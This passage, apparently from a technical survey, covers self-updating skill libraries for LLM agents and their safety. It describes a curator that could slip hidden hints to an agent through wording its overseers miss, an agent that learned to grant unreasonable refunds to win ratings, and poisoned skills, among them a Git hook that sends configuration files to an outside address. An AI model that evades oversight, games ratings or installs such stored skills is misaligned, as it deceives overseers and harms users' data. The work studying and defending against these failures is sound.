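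A larger curator did not always give better results. With the same 8-billion-parameter agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the curator gave 50.7%, well below the result with the small trained curator. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the agent, the two curators gave almost equal results, at 79.3% and 80.2%. This suggests that skills written by a strong model may not suit a weaker agent.

*EASE* provides more evidence that a curator adapts to its agent. The paper trained separate curators with different acting agents, and each curator did best with the agent it had trained with. It then introduced a single curator that receives a summary of the agent's recent behaviour. If the environment keeps rejecting the agent's actions, for example, this curator may write skills that check an action's conditions before attempting it.

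The two systems also assign credit differently. In *SkillOS*, every edit in a series gets the same credit, even if no later task uses the skill. *EASE* trains the curator only on edits that pass two tests. First, a later task must retrieve the edited skill, or would have retrieved the old version if the curator hadn't changed it. Second, the agent's actions on that task must differ enough from its actions without skills. An edit that passes both tests probably had an effect, but not necessarily a good one. The reward for the whole series determines whether the curator learns to repeat the edit.

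Both systems move long-horizon optimization into the consolidation step. In the notation of the previous section, the weight $w_k$ on later rewards is above zero for the curator, while the acting agent's model weights don't change. The curator's training horizon is one group of tasks, but its learned behavior persists after its developers freeze it for use.

This makes oversight harder. In *MONA*'s loan experiment, a model trained against a frozen decision-maker learned to pass it hints through the tone of a text. A curator trained against a frozen acting agent could do something similar, because any wording that raises later scores earns reward, whether or not a person would recognize it as a sound procedure. People can read the skills as ordinary text, which makes obvious tricks easier to find, but they may still miss subtle ones.

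### What the records leave out

Suppose an agent handles tasks on a shop's administration site. So far, all its tasks have been about customer reviews, which are under the Marketing menu, and it has never opened the Reports menu. Later tasks will require sales figures, which the site can export from Reports. Opening that menu now would take an extra click without raising the current score, so an agent optimized for that score has no reason to do it.

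The consolidation step can't fill this gap from the records. Imagine that site A has an export button under Reports and site B has only a page for printing. If the agent never opens the menu, its histories on the two sites, $H^A$ and $H^B$, can be identical. The consolidation step $g$ then produces the same library for both:

$$H^A = H^B \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(L, H^A) = g(L, H^B)$$

If $g$ involves chance, it draws from the same range of libraries in both cases. A language model may predict from its general training that a Reports menu contains an export button, but that prediction would be right for site A and wrong for site B. Training the curator on later rewards doesn't help, because its only input is still the agent's records.

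The loss may be brief. If the first task about sales figures leads the agent to the export button, the next revision of the library can include it. Suppose finding the button takes five extra clicks and a revision follows every ten episodes. Then at most ten tasks need the extra clicks, or 50 clicks in total. The loss lasts much longer if the agent finds a slower method that works, such as copying figures from individual orders, because it then completes every task and may never find the export button.

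A curator with a long horizon could write a skill that makes later agents look through unfamiliar menus. This might recover the information, but the acting agent would be exploring for the benefit of later tasks while its own reward still covered only the current episode.

DreamCoder and ASI build functions only from successful attempts, so unsolved tasks add nothing to their libraries. A method that also uses failed attempts has more data, but a failure may show only that one approach doesn't work. If no episode in a survival game ever reaches diamond, the records contain no example of how to mine it.

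Even correct solutions may lack anything general. A language model could work out the three date questions from the start of this report without writing any date arithmetic:

```python
print("03/12/2021")
print("12/23/2023")
print("06/01/2018")
```

These scripts are shorter than the originals and score as well, but they contain no subtraction to turn into `date_before`. To recover the method, a consolidation step would have to solve the questions again, which is possible only if the records include the questions. The previous section's comparison assumed the step could extract a useful function from one-off code, which is not true for solutions like these.

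Sometimes the tasks have no reusable structure to recover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect this is true of competition mathematics. In such cases, neither a better consolidation step nor an acting agent that wrote more general code would help.

### Invented tasks, curricula and failure records

One way to gather missing information is to assign exploration as a task. If the task is to list what each menu contains, an agent that optimizes only its current score has a reason to open the Reports menu. Whoever chooses the task then decides what might be useful later, so the agent doesn't have to plan beyond its current task. But exploration uses time and computation that could go to real work, and practicing on a live site could alter real data.

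*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) takes this approach with robots that practise on tasks the system proposes. The proposer uses descriptions of the stored skills, and successful attempts supply new functions. A proposer can still miss things its inputs give no hint of, such as a feature behind an unlabelled icon. DreamCoder's invented tasks only recombine functions already in the library, so they can't reveal anything new about the environment.

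A curriculum helps when a task is too hard to solve at first but easier tasks lead up to it, as with sorting in DreamCoder. Reordering tasks can make better use of the information in them, as ReGAL's results on drawings showed, but it can't supply an intermediate task missing from the set. Voyager avoids that restriction by having GPT-4 propose the next task.

Systems differ in how much they learn from failures. The prompt in *SkillForge* allows failures to be used only to clarify when a skill applies. SpeedRunner's coding agent used repeated `not_found` results to repair a travel function. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, repeated failures can lead the system to draft a new helper from existing operations. The helper is a guess about what is missing, so the system labels it *experimental*, as it does every new skill, until later attempts show how well it works.

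### How flaws persist

A function can pass every test on familiar inputs and still be unsafe on new ones. The following code unpacks an archive, a single file that contains other files. `read_entries` and `write_file` stand for ordinary file operations:

```python
def extract(archive, folder):
    for name, data in read_entries(archive):
        write_file(folder / name, data)

extract("photos.tar", Path("holiday"))
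# Contains beach.jpg: writes holiday/beach.jpg

extract("a.tar", Path("holiday"))
# Contains ../settings.txt: overwrites a file outside the folder
```

In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so an archive's creator can choose a file name that leads outside `holiday`. A consolidation step that compares outputs on `photos.tar` would accept this function because it behaves like the original script. If many solutions unpack archives, compression also gives the function a high score.

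When tasks share a function, a flaw in it affects all of them. Suppose an agent writes unsafe code in one of every five scripts. If 40 tasks each have their own script, about eight will be unsafe. If all 40 call one function written with the same error rate, the expected number is still eight, but there is an 80% chance that none is unsafe and a 20% chance that all are. Sharing code therefore makes it more likely that many tasks are unsafe at once, but a single repair fixes every later call.

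### Experiments on stored tools and skills

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents create and reuse tools. They wrote 25 cases, each aimed at a different type of security flaw. In each case, the agent first received a harmless task, during which it might create and store a tool, and then a similar task with a possible security risk. One case involved archives, and the danger in the second task was a path such as `../etc/passwd`. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent's behaviour in the second task was unsafe, and whether the fault was in the tool or in how the agent used it.

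The table shows the range and average across eight models:

| Result in the second task | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 56% | 76% | 65.5% |
| Unsafe because of the tool itself | 24% | 48% | 34.5% |
| Unsafe because of how the agent used it | 20% | 40% | 31.0% |

The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o, not the average. Nearly half of the unsafe cases involved a secure tool that the agent used without the necessary precautions. Inspecting functions when they enter the library would not prevent these cases.

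In another example, an agent built a tool that removed personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data. This may have been adequate for that task, but when the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Shao and colleagues designed each case to invite a particular flaw, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. With 25 cases per model, one case changes a rate by four percentage points. They also didn't compare the results with those of agents that did the second task without a stored tool, so the rates don't show how much reuse added to the risk. The acting agent created the tools, with no separate consolidation step to review them.

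Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied libraries that a separate process updates in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, and included a comparison with no learning. They used 525 tasks, divided into 25 series of 21. The first 18 tasks in each series alternate between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three related harmless ones. An update method revises the library after every three tasks, and the test system deletes everything else between tasks. The last three tasks are harmless, and the agent does them in a new session with the final library.

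In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points when programmers save or share code. This hook sends local configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, a user asks only for the standard hooks. The agent follows the saved skill and installs the file-sending script, although it handles the same request safely when it doesn't have the skill.

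All 21 combinations of agent and update method in the experiment produced unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A designer who looked only at task success could therefore choose a method that makes the agent more dangerous.

These results show that harm can spread through a library alone, but not how often it would in normal use. An attacker writes nine of the 21 tasks in each series. The series also follow three patterns that Mao and colleagues kept because those patterns had produced an unsafe skill or turned a harmless task harmful in trials. All four agents ran on the same language model, so the 21 combinations are less varied than they may seem.

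### Reading, testing, tracking and removing changes

Designers can check a library in several ways, and each would deal differently with the flaw in `extract`:

| Check | What it could do about `extract` | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the change | Show a reviewer that nothing checks the path | A sound function that a later task uses unsafely |
| Tests | Reveal the flaw if a test archive contains `..` | Any kind of input that the tests leave out |
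| Version history | Identify the edit that added it and the tasks that called it | Harm that nobody has noticed |
| Removal | Prevent further calls | Damage already done, and copies of the code elsewhere |

How well a language model reviews code depends on its instructions. Shao and colleagues gave six models copies of popular software projects containing hidden malicious code and asked them to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the projects. When the prompt explicitly required a safety assessment, that model refused 69.0% and another model's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%, but both still failed to refuse nearly a third. Since all 371 samples were malicious, the test doesn't measure how many safe projects models would reject under the stricter prompt.

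A separate review also helps with code that an agent writes for safety. The system in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes programs to check whether another agent's actions are dangerous. On average, more than 20% of the new programs contained vulnerabilities. An auditing agent found faults and sent the programs back for repair, which reduced the vulnerable share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for finance tasks with GPT-4o. A language model identified the vulnerabilities, so these figures would not include flaws that both it and the auditor missed.

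Automatic scanning can help people decide what to read first. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan flagged 26.1% of the skills it examined for possibly dangerous patterns that need review. These are not confirmed attacks, and the researchers did not run the flagged skills to see whether anyone could exploit them. A small library is easier to review, and in TroVE's study people also checked solutions faster when they used a few shared functions.

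Tests are good evidence when later inputs vary in the same ways as the test inputs. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) froze three robot skills written as code and ran each on 50 new layouts of objects. The skills succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts, in line with their earlier test scores. But if every new layout is of a familiar kind, even thousands of successful runs may not reveal a fault like the one in `extract`.

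Written skills need more repeated tests because the agent has to interpret them. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) found that an unchanged skill package scored differently across repeated attempts on 20 of 85 tasks. A skill with a 50% chance of passing one test has only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

Version history makes it possible to trace a problem to its source. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent added each interaction to its memory, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Because the researchers had tested regularly and kept a record of changes, they had only ten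 rounds to search.

SpeedRunner and TeleTune both keep earlier versions of their libraries. Huang and colleagues did not test SpeedRunner without this history, so the history's contribution to performance is unknown. For safety, it mainly lets designers restore an earlier library and find the tasks that a bad function may have affected.

Removal rules have to distinguish a bad function from an unlucky one. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects new skills until there is enough evidence about them. It then removes a skill as harmful if even an optimistic estimate of its usefulness is negative:

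$$\bar{u} + z \cdot \text{SE} < 0$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the skill's average measured effect, SE is the standard error of that average, and $z$ sets the level of confidence. Suppose a skill seems to lower success by 0.10 and $z$ is 2. With a standard error of 0.08, the optimistic estimate is 0.06 and the skill stays. If more data lowers the standard error to 0.04, the estimate falls to −0.02 and the skill is removed. The waiting period protects new skills better than TroVE's trimming rule.

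*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* uses a simpler rule that hides any skill with at least ten uses and a success rate of 20% or lower. Neither rule would remove `extract`, because it works on nearly every archive. Measures of usefulness don't detect a usually helpful function that is dangerous in a few cases.

Mao and colleagues therefore track harm separately in their safeguard, SafeEvolve. A language model reviews each new skill and marks unsafe passages, which a second component can delete or narrow but not add to. When a task ends in harm, the system counts it against every skill the agent retrieved and retires a skill once the evidence against it passes a threshold. In tests with one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but some deletions also removed steps that harmless tasks needed. A second version, which replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair, lowered harm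 by 16.0 percentage points and kept success within 1.3 points of the unprotected system. These results cover review and removal together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

A harm count works only if someone or something recognizes the harm. Until that happens, limits on what the code can reach may be the only protection. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and they recommend sandboxing and monitoring for systems that improve themselves by writing code.

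A deleted function can also return, because the past solutions that led to it are usually still in the history and the next consolidation may extract the same code again. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* keeps a record of harmful skills and bars them permanently. TeleTune gives its optimizer a list of recently rejected edits for a similar reason. With such a record, the system still has to detect the old flaw under a new name, which is difficult if it compares only names or wording. It is safer to correct or remove the past solutions as well.
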